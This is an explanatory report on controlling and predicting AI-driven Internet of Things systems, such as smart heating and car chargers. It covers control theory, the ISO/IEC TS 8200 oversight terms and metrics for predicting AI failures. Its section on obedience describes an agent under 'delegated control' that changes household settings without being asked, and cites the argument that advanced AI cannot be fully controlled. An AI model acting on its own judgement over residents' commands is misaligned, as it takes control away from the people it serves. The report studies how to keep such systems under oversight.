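# Controllability and Predictability of AI-Driven Internet of Things Systems

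## AI-driven Internet of Things systems and the problem they raise

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical devices that sense or act on the world and exchange data over a network. *IoT device*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines such a device as having at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as temperature or electric current. An actuator, such as a valve, motor, heater or switch, changes something physical. In an AI-driven IoT system, learned models or AI agents choose some of the actuators' actions.

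About 21 billion IoT devices were active worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow* (2026), which forecasts 48 billion for 2035. IoT Analytics, another market research firm, estimated 21.1 billion for the same date. Consumer products make up more than half of both totals. Transforma Insights includes televisions, smart speakers and electronic shelf labels, so its figure is only an upper limit on the number of devices under AI control.

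### Feedback loops, and where the computing happens

The controller is whatever chooses the actuators' actions. It may be a fixed rule, a learned model, an AI agent or a person. Sensors, controller and actuators usually form a loop, which NIST's *Control Loop* describes for industrial equipment. The sensors send measurements to the controller, which compares them with a set point (the value someone has asked for) and sends commands to the actuators. The actuators and outside disturbances change the process, and the sensors then measure its new state. A system's state consists of the quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how it will evolve, such as the temperatures of the air and walls in a house or the charge in a battery.

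A household thermostat set to 20 °C switches the heating on when it measures 19 °C, and the warmer air changes its next measurement. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller and the room affect each other. A timer that starts the heating at six every morning, whatever the temperature, runs in open loop. According to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control-engineering textbook, feedback corrects for things nobody modelled, such as an open window, but it also lets sensor noise affect the system's behaviour, and badly designed feedback can make a system unstable. For example, a radiator keeps giving off heat after its valve closes, so a controller that reacts too strongly to a cold reading will overshoot, then overcorrect, and the room will swing between too hot and too cold.

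The controller need not sit next to the thing it controls. Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök (2026), in *Agentic IoT*, a survey of AI agents in IoT systems, divide the computing into three layers:

- The device layer contains the sensors, the actuators and the small processors built into them. Programs here have little memory and energy, and complete a round of sensing and acting within milliseconds.
- The edge layer consists of gateways and servers near the devices, such as a hub in a house or a computer in a substation. Programs here combine data from many devices and coordinate them over seconds.
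- The cloud layer consists of remote data centres, which have the most computing power and the widest view of the system. Planning there may take minutes or hours.

Readings, events and logs travel up through these layers, while goals, policies and commands travel down. A slow decision in the cloud therefore constrains many fast decisions below it. If the connection fails, the lower layers continue with the last policy they received. Sevinç and colleagues present this as a reference design, so the timescales are targets that an installed system may not meet. Many consumer products skip the middle layer and send every reading straight to the manufacturer's cloud.

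### Three kinds of controller

The same survey compares IoT systems by what makes the decisions. The table condenses that comparison.

| | Fixed rules ("IoT") | Trained models ("AIoT") | Language-model agents ("Agentic IoT") |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chooses the action | Rules that fire when an event occurs | A machine-learning model built for the task | A large language model that reasons in steps |
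| Planning | Workflows written in advance | Optimisation or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Splitting a goal into steps and replanning when conditions change |
| Learning | None | Training before or during use | Continuous, with retrieval from stored records |
| Use of other software | Fixed links between systems | Links that a model helps to operate | The agent selects tools and calls them |
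| Autonomy | Low | Low to medium | Medium to high |

A car charger can belong to any of the three columns. Under a fixed rule, it starts at 18:00 every day. With a trained model, it starts when forecasts of prices and the owner's habits indicate that charging will be cheap. With a language-model agent, the owner types that the car must be ready early for a flight. The agent looks up the flight in a calendar, requests a price forecast, works out a schedule and sends commands to the charger through the manufacturer's software interface.

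Agentic IoT is AI-driven IoT in which AI agents repeatedly perceive, reason, plan, act and learn, with physical devices among their tools. Sevinç and colleagues point out that some of these agents' tool calls have physical effects, unlike those of an agent that works only with software. In their design, a shared safety module therefore checks each call against operating limits before it is carried out. The systems they review include a cotton-farming assistant that combines field sensor and weather data to recommend irrigation, and a smart-home system in which one model interprets what a resident wants and passes tasks to specialised agents.

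The boundaries between the three kinds of system are less clear than the columns suggest. The survey's collection of agentic studies includes agent designs from the 2010s, before large language models existed, and a network of water dispensers for disaster relief that coordinate through reinforcement learning without a language model. "Continuous learning" is also more an aim than a description of current systems. Sevinç and colleagues write later in the survey that today's agentic systems mostly run on models that stay fixed or that someone retrains at intervals. A single installation often combines all three kinds, with an agent setting goals, a trained model forecasting, and a fixed rule inside the device cutting the power if something overheats.

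### A neighbourhood on one feeder

A neighbourhood of homes with smart heating, car chargers and batteries is a convenient small example. The homes share a feeder, the low-voltage cables that run from a local transformer to the houses. Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026) simulated such a neighbourhood in *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, using a standard test network that represents a rural German feeder. The network has 92 households, seven small businesses and a 250 kVA transformer, which corresponds to roughly 250 kW of household load.

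Each electric car in the simulation has a 60 kWh battery and an 11 kW charger. Each heat pump draws up to 8 kW, delivers 3.5 units of heat for every unit of electricity, and can store some of that heat. These are large loads for such a network. Without any cars or heat pumps, the winter peak uses about 38% of the transformer's rating. About fourteen chargers running at full power at that time would use the rest.

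As a stress case, Hein and colleagues chose heat pumps larger than most houses need. American studies use smaller equipment. *Quantifying the power grid hosting capacity gained by coordinating distributed solar* (2026) uses about 5 to 6 kW for the average home heat pump, and *Stochastic framework for scheduling preemptive upgrades of distribution transformers* (2025) uses 7.2 kW for a home charger. The second study also models drivers as plugging in around 6:30 p.m., when households are already using a lot of power.

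Much of this demand can shift to other times, which makes the neighbourhood interesting for control. A car that sits at home for fourteen hours needs about one hour of charging. On the coldest evening in the German simulation, stored heat can keep a house warm for two to three hours with its heat pump off. Home batteries, which Hein and colleagues leave out, add more flexibility. *CityLearn v3* (Fonseca, Ferreira et al., 2026) includes them in a simulator for testing controllers on groups of buildings that share locally generated energy.

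### Why people hand over the decisions

Using that freedom requires too many decisions to make by hand. If three in ten connections on the German feeder have a car and three in ten have a heat pump, its small transformer serves about 60 flexible devices. Hein and colleagues divide time into quarter-hours, the same resolution as the electricity prices they use, so these devices need 5,760 settings a day. The American test feeder in *Quantifying the power grid hosting capacity gained by coordinating distributed solar* serves about 840 homes and, at the same rates of ownership, would need around 48,000 settings a day.

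Grid operators describe the same pressure. The International Energy Agency's commentary *Why AI and energy are the new power couple* (2023) reports that the growing number of chargers and rooftop solar installations makes power flows less predictable, and it calls for stronger analytical tools. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024), a US government laboratory, reports that balancing all these inputs and outflows strains the people who run the system. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, gives speed and data volume as its reasons for using machine learning. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning that sorts through weather, consumption and grid measurements in real time so that operators can decide faster in critical moments.

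ERCOT describes decision support, in which software recommends and a person acts. The neighbourhood is more automated, because no trained operator watches the individual charger. A resident enters a departure time and a comfortable temperature, and software does the rest. In *System Design in the Era of IoT*, a paper on engineering autonomous systems, Sifakis (2018) expects industrial IoT to work this way too, with cooperating agents running fast closed loops and people intervening only outside normal operation, to change a parameter or deal with a dangerous situation.

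Speed is a weaker reason to use language-model agents than to use automation in general. Many IoT control loops need a response within milliseconds, and Sevinç and colleagues list the delay from multi-step reasoning and tool calls as an unsolved problem. The advantage of these agents is that they can turn a vague request in ordinary language into commands for equipment from several manufacturers, work that the resident or an installer would otherwise have to do.

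### One decision, from reading to effect

In an example that uses figures from Hein and colleagues, a car's owner gets home at five o'clock on a weekday evening in January, after a commute that used 9 kWh, and plugs in the car. The car's electronics measure 36 kWh in the battery and send that reading to the controller. The controller also has a price for every quarter-hour, a departure time of half past seven the next morning, and an instruction that the battery must hold at least 45 kWh by then.

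One equation links what the controller does to what happens in the battery:

E(t) = E(t−1) + 0.95 · p(t) · 0.25 − D(t)

E is the stored energy in kWh, and p is the charging power, which ranges from 0 to 11 kW. The factor 0.95 is the charging efficiency, 0.25 is the length of a step in hours, and D is the energy a trip uses. To add 9 kWh, the charger must draw about 9.5 kWh from the grid, which takes three quarter-hours at full power and part of a fourth. The controller picks the cheapest of the night's 58 quarter-hours, for example those just after two in the morning.

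At two o'clock the controller sends the command. If the controller runs in the cloud, the command crosses the internet and the home network before it reaches the charger. The charger closes a switch and the car begins to draw 11 kW. Fifteen minutes later the battery holds 2.6 kWh more, and a new reading goes back to the controller, completing one cycle of the loop.

Hein and colleagues compute such schedules a week at a time using linear programming, an exact optimisation method that involves no learning. In an AI-driven version, a trained model might forecast the trips or choose the hours. A language-model agent might first have to infer from a message that tomorrow's departure is at five.

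Outside the loop, the same 11 kW also adds about 4% of the transformer's rating to the load and slightly lowers the voltage along the cable. The controller receives no measurement of either effect, since in this version of the simulation the households exchange no information and the optimisation contains no transformer limit. Neighbouring controllers use the same prices and may well have chosen the same quarter-hours.

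A command can also fail to have its intended effect. Fonseca and colleagues built their simulator to record requested actions separately from applied ones. If a controller orders charging for a car that isn't plugged in, the simulator records the request and an applied power of zero. If a battery command would exceed a limit on the house's supply, it records both the original and the reduced value. They chose this design partly because of conditions in a European demonstration project with nine houses, an office building, a factory and more than 20 car chargers. In that project, the meters and chargers reported at different rates, values went missing, commands could fail, and members and equipment could join or leave during the study.

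Makers of safety-critical machines have traditionally dealt with such problems by fixing every part of the design before the product goes into use. Sifakis gives the example of aircraft makers, who buy enough microprocessors in advance for an estimated 50 years of production so that the certified hardware never changes. This approach does not work for a neighbourhood system that can gain a household and a software update in the same day, and Sifakis concludes that designers cannot guarantee such systems' essential properties at design time. Some researchers go further and argue that an IoT system run by AI inherits AI's own control problem, which would make full control and prediction impossible.

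People buy AI-driven IoT systems to control and predict things such as the temperature of a house, the cost of charging a car, and tomorrow's load on a transformer. No one has yet worked out how to control and predict the systems themselves when many of them act on the same cables at the same time.

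## What it means for such a system to be controllable

"Controllable" has two established meanings that apply to AI-driven IoT systems. In control engineering, a system is controllable if suitable inputs could steer it from any state to any other in a finite time. In writing on AI oversight, a system is controllable if a person or another outside agent can intervene in its operation effectively and in time. A smart home can be controllable in one sense but not the other.

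### One heater, two rooms

The engineering definition goes back to Rudolf Kalman's work of the early 1960s. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, a review of the field, start from a linear model, as most control theory does. In discrete time steps the model is:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k)

Here x(k) lists the n state variables at step k, and u(k) lists the inputs. The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, and B describes how the inputs affect it.

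Suppose a house has a living room with a heater and a bedroom without one, and it is 0 °C outside. After an hour, each room's temperature is a mixture of its own old temperature (70%), its neighbour's (20%) and the outdoor temperature (10%, which adds nothing at zero). The heater adds u degrees to the living room. With these round numbers the model becomes:

living(k+1) = 0.7·living(k) + 0.2·bedroom(k) + u(k)

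bedroom(k+1) = 0.2·living(k) + 0.7·bedroom(k)

When the heater adds one degree, the two temperatures first change by (1, 0), which is B. An hour later, some of that heat has passed through the wall and the change is (0.7, 0.2), which is AB. These changes point in different directions, so some mix of earlier and later heating can produce any pair of temperatures.

Kalman's rank condition is a general test for this. It uses the matrix formed by placing B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side. The system is controllable if and only if this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent. The matrix stops at Aⁿ⁻¹B because higher powers of A would not increase the rank. For the two rooms, the columns (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.2) give a determinant of 0.2. Since this is not zero, the rank is 2 and the house is controllable with one heater.

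If both rooms start at 15 °C and the heater stays off, both will be at 12.15 °C after two hours. To have the living room at 20 °C and the bedroom at 14 °C by then, the heater must add 9.25 degrees in the first hour and about 1.4 in the second.

To reach a target of 18 °C and 17 °C, the heater would have to add 24.25 degrees in the first hour, which takes the living room to almost 38 °C, and then remove 11 degrees in the second hour, which no heater can do. Kalman's condition allows this because it puts no limit on the size or sign of the inputs, or on what happens along the way. Such detours are normal, and Liu and Barabási report that when a system has fewer inputs than state variables, the path that takes least effort can lead far away even if the target is close to the starting point.

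A system that can reach a state may not be able to stay there. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012) point out in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks* that holding several quantities at chosen values takes at least as many independent inputs as quantities. If the heater keeps the living room at 18 °C, which takes 3 degrees of heat an hour, the bedroom settles at 12 °C, and the heater cannot also hold it at a different temperature.

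### When one heater is not enough

A perfectly insulated wall between the rooms would make the house uncontrollable. The heat would never reach the bedroom, and both columns of Kalman's matrix would point along the living room's axis.

A less obvious failure can occur when heat reaches both rooms. Replace the heater with a boiler that always sends the same amount of heat to each. B is now (1, 1) and AB is (0.9, 0.9), which points in the same direction, so the rank is 1. The boiler can bring the average temperature to any value, but it cannot affect the difference between the rooms, which halves every hour and stays at zero if the rooms start equal.

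This failure occurs only if the rooms lose heat at exactly the same rate. If the bedroom loses 11% of its warmth each hour instead of 10%, AB becomes (0.9, 0.89), the rank rises to 2, and the house counts as controllable. But to go from 15 °C in both rooms to 20 °C and 17 °C in two hours, the boiler would have to add about 280 degrees to each room and then remove about 243. Cowan and colleagues call such systems almost uncontrollable and write that engineers in practice treat the hard-to-move states as uncontrollable, because moving them takes excessive inputs.

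### From two rooms to a network

Kalman's test is hard to apply to a whole street because nobody knows every coefficient in A, and Liu and Barabási note that rounding errors can spoil the calculation when n is large. In the 1970s C.-T. Lin developed an alternative that needs only a diagram of which variables influence which. A system is structurally controllable if some choice of non-zero strengths for the links would satisfy Kalman's condition. If one choice does, almost all do, and the exceptions depend on exact coincidences between the numbers.

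*Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) uses this idea to calculate how many input signals a network needs. The nodes that must each receive their own signal are called driver nodes. They can be found using a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Every node that no link in this set points to is a driver node. If there are none, a single signal to any node is enough.

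A chain, where each node influences the next, needs a signal only at its first node, because every link can be in the matching. A star, where a central node influences three others, needs three signals, because only one link can be in the matching. As with the shared boiler, someone who controls only the centre can move the outer nodes together but cannot set them independently.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks. About a third of the nodes in the Texas power grid were driver nodes, compared with about 80% in networks of genes that regulate one another. A network of 77 people at a manufacturing company needed only one driver node. When the researchers shuffled the links but kept the number going into and out of each node the same, the share of driver nodes hardly changed. Sparse networks in which some nodes had far more links than others needed the most driver nodes,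 and driver nodes tended not to be the best-connected nodes.

If this held for IoT systems, a designer could use a map of a neighbourhood's connections to count the separate commands the neighbourhood needs. Cowan and colleagues accept the mathematics but object that it assumes a node's state never changes unless another node or an input acts on it. Most real things drift back towards some resting value by themselves, as a warm room cools. In a wiring diagram, that tendency is a link from the node to itself. Once every node has such a link, each one matches itself, no driver nodes are left over, and a single signal can control a network of any shape. They call this conclusion mathematically true but neither reasonable nor practical. They take it as a sign that structural controllability is the wrong tool, and recommend calculating how large the inputs would have to be.

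Liu and Barabási answer that the objection assumes each node's own behaviour is independent of every other's. If all the nodes drift back at the same rate, the system needs exactly as many driver nodes as it would without drift. A mix of rates makes the system easier to control, and with two rates, the number of driver nodes is lowest when half the nodes have each rate.

A neighbourhood contains equipment of both kinds. A battery keeps its charge when no current flows, much as Liu and colleagues assumed. In the earlier model of a car battery, the coefficient on the stored energy is exactly 1, so sixty such batteries responding to one common signal have a rank of 1, whatever their sizes. Rooms lose heat, and if their insulation differs, one common signal can in theory control them all. In practice, doing so would require inputs like the boiler's 280 degrees.

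Liu and Barabási also give results on effort, measured as the sum of squared inputs over time. In the linear networks they describe, the effort needed to move the system in the most difficult direction grows exponentially with the number of nodes if only one node receives a signal. If every node receives its own signal, the effort grows more slowly than the number of nodes. By this measure, giving each charger and heat pump its own command greatly reduces the effort, even where one signal would pass Kalman's test.

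All of this concerns linear models, but real devices switch on and off, reach their maximum power and follow learned policies. Liu and Barabási doubt that a general theory of controllability for nonlinear systems is feasible. Studies of biological networks suggest that the linear results can mislead. *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* (Gates and Rocha, 2016) used models of gene regulation in fruit flies, yeast and a flowering plant. Methods based only on the wiring diagram sometimes underestimated and sometimes overestimated how many variables had to be controlled. *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks* (Jiang and Lai, 2019) ranked nodes by how well each could restore a network after a collapse. The best-connected nodes mattered most, while linear theory gives more weight to poorly connected ones. Neither study tested an IoT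 system, but their results are reasons not to rely on a driver-node count for one.

### Being able to intervene

Kalman's condition concerns what some sequence of inputs could do, and the rank is the same whether a resident, a manufacturer or a faulty program chooses that sequence. When AI chooses the inputs, people also need to know whether they can intervene.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, in 2024. This technical specification defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in how the system functions. ISO uses "controller" to mean an authorised human or other external agent. This report calls that role the "overseer", to distinguish it from the controller that normally runs the devices. The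 specification also covers how to observe an AI system's state, how to hand over control of it and what resources that takes, and how to test that the handover works.

The table gives the specification's main terms, with examples from a house heated by a heat pump.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control point | A part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control | The wall switch, the thermostat dial, the "off" button in the app |
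| Span of control | The control points available for a specific purpose | For limiting electricity use, the power settings of the heat pump and the car charger |
| Engagement of control | An overseer takes over a set of control points | A resident switches the app to manual |
| Disengagement of control | An overseer releases those control points | The resident switches back to automatic |
| Transfer of control | A handover of control points from one overseer to another, without any command to the equipment | The resident gives an installer access |
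| Cost of control | The resources an intervention uses, and its external effects | Time spent in the app, a cold bathroom |
| Safe state | A state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control | Heating held at a level that keeps the pipes from freezing |
| Out-of-control state | An unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions | A heat pump with a failed connection and a broken wall switch, in a house that is getting too cold |

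A system is controllable in this sense if it presents its state well enough for an overseer to control it, and if it accepts and carries out instructions that change that state. Kalman's condition covers only steering. Engineers treat the first requirement separately as observability, which is whether a system's state can be worked out from its measurements.

The ISO specification also uses "state" differently from the two-room model, where a state is a pair of temperatures that can take any values. In the specification, a state is a stage of operation, such as "charging" or "standby", and designers should choose stages that last long enough for someone to test them. An overseer only needs to be able to reach a limited set of states that the people affected find acceptable, so a charger that can only stop or continue might count as controllable.

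In other respects, the specification requires more than Kalman's definition does. Ideally, a handover of control takes a reasonable amount of time and energy and causes little interruption. An intervention counts as effective only if it works as intended, uses the right control points and has acceptable side effects. ISO also warns that designers cannot list every state of a system built on deep learning because they cannot determine all its possible outputs in advance, and it classes uncertain states as unsafe.

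In ISO's scheme, the overseer of an AI system can be a person or a separate program, but not the system itself. Software that checks an agent's commands against operating limits could count as an overseer if it is separate from the agent and has the authority to intervene.

### What counts as obeying

Even when an instruction arrives and the system acts on it, the result may not be what the person wanted. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to "Please stop the car!" The same distinctions apply to a resident who tells a home agent to turn off the heating on a January night:

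- Under explicit control, the agent switches the heat pump off at once, even if the pipes may freeze before morning.
- Under implicit control, it follows the command as far as is safe. It stops heating the rooms but keeps enough warmth in the house to protect the pipes.
- Under aligned control, it works out what the resident probably wants. If the bedroom is 23 °C and it is eleven o'clock, it cools the bedroom and leaves the baby's room alone.
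- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command. It has already lowered the temperature because its model predicts that the family will sleep better.

In 2020, Yampolskiy wrote that assistants such as Siri were under explicit control. A language-model agent that plans a car's charging around the driver's flight is already attempting aligned control.

As control moves from explicit to delegated, the resident has less say over what the equipment does and depends more on the agent's judgement. Literal obedience protects a resident from an agent that guesses wrong, but not from a badly worded command. Yampolskiy concludes that neither people in control nor AI in control gives both control and safety, as part of arguing that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. The paper is mainly about a superintelligence that improves itself, however, and it describes a fixed program that plays noughts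 and crosses as fully controllable.

A home heating system falls between these extremes and can be under several kinds of control at once. The wall switch gives explicit control, and the overnight schedule is delegated to the agent. ISO's two conditions apply to all four kinds because they concern whether an instruction gets through and takes effect, not how literally the agent should take it.

### Where the meanings come apart

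Suppose a family goes away for a week in January, and the heating agent misreads their calendar and lets the house cool to 5 °C. The living-room heater can still steer both temperatures, so the house still passes Kalman's test. But the heating is out of control in ISO's terms, because the manufacturer's cloud service is down, so commands from the app don't arrive, and nobody is home to use the wall switch.

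Restoring the connection would not warm the living room quickly. If the heater can add at most 3 degrees an hour and it is 0 °C outside, the room reaches only 14.5 °C after ten hours at full power. Kalman's "finite time" sets no deadline, but an intervention that comes too late has failed. Whether people notice such problems and intervene successfully is a separate question that experiments would have to answer.

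An off switch can cause harm even when it works correctly. In the two-room model, a house that starts at 18 °C in both rooms drops below freezing within ten hours if someone turns the heating off when it is −10 °C outside. The system meets both of ISO's conditions, because it shows its state and accepts and carries out the instruction, but it ends in an unsafe state. A thermostat that ignores a request for 26 °C and stays at 20 °C, on the other hand, has failed to operate as specified without putting anyone in danger. ISO therefore classifies failures separately from unsafe states, and gives the example of a credit system that wrongly blocks a loan without becoming unsafe. "Off" is usually a safe state for a car charger, but for a heat pump in winter, designers need to build in another safe state that an overseer can switch it to.

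Devices that each obey their owners can still form a collection that nobody controls. On the German feeder described earlier, about 60 flexible devices share one transformer, and each may stop as soon as its owner tells it to. The transformer's load is the sum of what all the connected homes and businesses draw, and no household can control that sum. Reducing it by 60 kW means pausing six chargers that are running at full power, and their six owners may be asleep or unaware of the problem. A single operator with access to every charger could do this easily, but there may be nobody who can when control is divided among dozens of households that each see only their own readings.

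The grid operator could instead broadcast one signal to slow every charger. That would bring the total under control, but with the same limitation as the shared boiler: the operator could not use that signal to exempt the one car that has to leave at five.

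## What it means for such a system to be predictable

A claim that a system is predictable means little unless it specifies the outcome, who is predicting it, what information they have and how far ahead they are looking. In the earlier example, a car charged in the cheapest quarter-hours of a January night. The manufacturer has the prices, the battery reading and the departure time, so that evening it can work out exactly which quarter-hours the car will use. The grid operator has only the prices, so it can make only a rough guess. A month earlier, neither could have predicted the quarter-hours because nobody had the prices yet, but both could have said with some confidence that the car would be ready by half past seven.

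### Predicting whether it will work

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a formal account of predictability that focuses on validity indicators, which are measurable outcomes of using an AI system, such as success, safety, response time or energy use. Predicting every action is often impractical, and people use AI partly to get results they could not have produced themselves. For example, a resident needs to know whether the bedroom will stay above 16 °C tonight, but not which valve settings will keep it there.

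The paper defines a system's unpredictability, Q, as the smallest average error that any affordable predictor can achieve:

Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V(t+h) | H(t)), v ) ]

H(t) is the history up to time t, including who used the system, for what, and how earlier uses turned out. V(t+h) is the validity indicator h steps later, and v is its actual value. A predictor p̂ converts the history into probabilities for V. F_b is the set of predictors that someone could build with a budget b of data, memory and computing. S scores each prediction against v, where lower scores are better, and E averages over the situations in which people use the system.

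For a yes-or-no outcome, S can be the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Suppose a driveway charger has a leaky socket. It rains on 30% of nights, and the charger's safety switch trips every time. Someone who knows only the failure rate does best by predicting a 70% chance of success every night. Their average score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

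If rain is forecast for 30% of nights and falls on 80% of those, the best achievable score improves from 0.21 to about 0.10. Someone who checks a rain gauge next to the charger at the moment of charging scores 0. The charger is the same in all three cases. For a night two months away, neither a forecast nor a gauge helps, so the best achievable score is again 0.21.

If the charger instead failed at random on 30% of nights, no amount of information would bring the score below 0.21. Someone who sees only a list of failures cannot tell the two chargers apart until they think to check the weather.

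A device that never works has an unpredictability, Q, of zero, because its failures are perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore weighs unpredictability against how well the system performs. It also defines a validity envelope, the largest set of conditions in which the average result is good enough and the predictor's error is small enough. The leaky charger's validity envelope consists of dry nights.

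Averaging has another drawback when failures are rare. If a charger catches fire at random on one night in a thousand, a predictor that gives a 99.9% chance of safety every night has a Brier score of 0.001. That score looks excellent, but the predictor gives no warning of the fire.

### Determinism, reliability, explanation and proof

A deterministic system always does the same thing from the same state and inputs, but that does not make it predictable. For example, a car charger might wait up to an hour after two o'clock so that it doesn't start at the same time as neighbouring chargers. Each night it doubles the previous night's delay and subtracts an hour if the result is an hour or more. Nothing in this rule is random, but a neighbour who times tonight's delay to within a few seconds cannot predict the delay two weeks from now. The owner can still predict that the car will be full by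 half past seven, whatever the delay.

Some software also varies more than its settings suggest. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 language models, running each agent five times on every task. They set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero where the model allowed it, but rounding differences and changing server load can still alter the output. Across the 15 models, agents that solved a task once often failed it on another run.

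Reliability, in the everyday sense of how often a device works, is a separate matter again. The leaky charger is unreliable yet predictable, and an owner who checks the forecast can charge the car at work. A charger that fails at random on 5% of nights is more reliable, but its owner never knows which morning the car will be empty. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, compare two driving systems in the same way. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, and they consider it safer than a system with fewer failures that come at random. This holds only if someone does take over after dark. (Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly and count predictability as part of it.)

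Explanations usually come after the event. A family may learn from a heating agent's log that it let the house cool because it misread a calendar, and still not know which entry it will misread next. But people may be able to predict a neural network's behavior quite well from its record even if nobody understands how it works.

Formal verification proves that a program meets a specification for every permitted input. For example, an engineer might prove that a charger's software never requests more than 11 kW. The owner could not work out from that proof when the charger will run or whether the car will be ready. Both can be predicted for a particular night, but only with some probability of being right.

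### How far ahead

How far a forecast can reach depends partly on what happens to small measurement errors. Take two copies of a system that start in almost the same state, with a gap of δ(0) between them. If the gap grows or shrinks roughly as δ(0)·e^(λt), then λ is the system's Lyapunov exponent, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. More exactly:

λ = lim (t→∞) lim (δ(0)→0) (1/t) · ln( δ(t) / δ(0) )

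A system with several state variables has several exponents, and the largest one usually matters most for forecasting.

When λ is negative, errors shrink over time. In the earlier two-room house, an error that is the same in both rooms shrinks by 10% an hour, so λ is ln 0.9, or about −0.105 per hour. If the starting temperatures are 1 °C too high, the forecast will be only 0.35 °C too high after ten hours, and by then it depends mainly on the weather and the residents. A car battery has a λ of zero, because a 1 kWh error in the reading stays at 1 kWh. When λ is positive, errors grow exponentially until they are as large as the system's whole range. A system is called chaotic if it stays within such a range while its errors grow in this way.

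For a positive λ, the prediction horizon is the time it takes the initial error to reach the largest error that someone can tolerate:

T ≈ (1/λ) · ln( tolerated error / initial error )

The charger with the doubling delay has a λ of ln 2, or about 0.69 per night, because any error in the measured delay doubles each night. Suppose the neighbour measures the delay to within 0.001 hours (3.6 seconds) and wants a forecast accurate to within 0.1 hours (six minutes). The forecast stays that accurate for about 6.6 nights, the time the error takes to grow a hundredfold. Each tenfold improvement in the measurement adds only about 3.3 nights.

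This calculation assumes a perfect model, no outside disturbances and an average rate of error growth, so real horizons are often shorter. It also applies only to the quantity being forecast. The charger will still start between two and three o'clock, however poor the forecast of its exact delay becomes. Devices that learn from one another's effects can also produce chaos, even without an odd rule like this one. A total over many devices may be easier to forecast than the behavior of any single device.

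### Whether control needs prediction

A system can be predictable without being controllable, and vice versa. The table gives one example of each combination, using "controllable" in the oversight sense.

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | A heat pump on a fixed timetable, with a working wall switch | The charger with the doubling delay, if its owner has a stop button |
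| **Not controllable** | A software update that the manufacturer will install at three on Sunday morning and the owner cannot refuse | A neighbour's heating agent that changes its plans with every message from its owner |

The neighbour's agent belongs in the last cell only for the people next door or the grid operator, because its owner can switch it off.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists control among the things that depend on predictability, citing a 2023 study by Beck and colleagues that calls predictability "a prerequisite for effective human control of artificial intelligence". The charger with a stop button is a counterexample, as are many ordinary feedback control systems.

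Suppose a room loses 10% of its warmth every hour when it is 0 °C outside, so the heater must add 2 degrees an hour to hold it at 20 °C. Someone then leaves a window open, which removes another degree an hour. If the heater stays at its old setting, the room cools towards 10 °C. A controller that adds an extra half-degree an hour for every degree below 20 °C keeps the room at about 18.3 °C, without a forecast or any information about the window. A controller that also responds to the accumulated error can bring the room back to 20 °C.

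The installer still had to predict that more heat would warm the room, and by roughly how much. Feedback can't make up for a serious mistake in that prediction. If the heater were four times as strong as the installer thought, the same setting would make the temperature swing up and down, with each swing 10% larger than the one before, until the heater reached its limits.

Good feedback control can make a system more predictable. With the half-degree rule and the right heater, only 40% of any error in the room's starting temperature remains after an hour, compared with 90% without the rule.

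Feedback reacts to errors that have already appeared, which is too late if an effect is delayed or irreversible. At the 95% charging efficiency used earlier, an 11 kW charger needs about 52 minutes to add 9 kWh to a battery. If charging starts only when the driver is ready to leave, the car won't be ready in time, so the controller needs a forecast of the departure. Similarly, turning up the heat can't repair a pipe that has already frozen and burst.

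However, preventing irreversible harm may not require predicting what the AI will do. Suppose it is −10 °C outside, the house is at 5 °C, and the gap between the two shrinks by 10% an hour without heating. The worst a heating agent can do is leave the heat off, and the house would then reach freezing point in just under four hours. The family can rely on that figure whatever the agent decides, provided the weather gets no colder and the agent controls only the heater. An alarm at 5 °C is useful if someone can restore the heating within that time.

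Beck and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. People need to know roughly what their own intervention will do. For irreversible harm, they also need a warning early enough to respond.

### Predicting AI failures case by case

A worst-case calculation cannot predict whether a language-model agent will misread a family's calendar. That prediction has to come from a person, the agent itself or a separate program trained on past successes and failures. People do not seem to be good at it. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer correctly.

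Researchers judge such predictions by their calibration and discrimination. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, the system succeeds in 80% of the cases given an 80% chance of success. Discrimination is how well the predictions separate successes from failures. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The predictor that always gave a 99.9% chance of no fire is well calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

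Pacchiardi and colleagues trained simple predictors for 41 language models, using only the text of each exam question. Most predictors were little better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. The researchers also measured the share of questions a predictor could approve while keeping the model's error rate on those questions below a set limit. For limits below 5%, the share fell to almost nothing.

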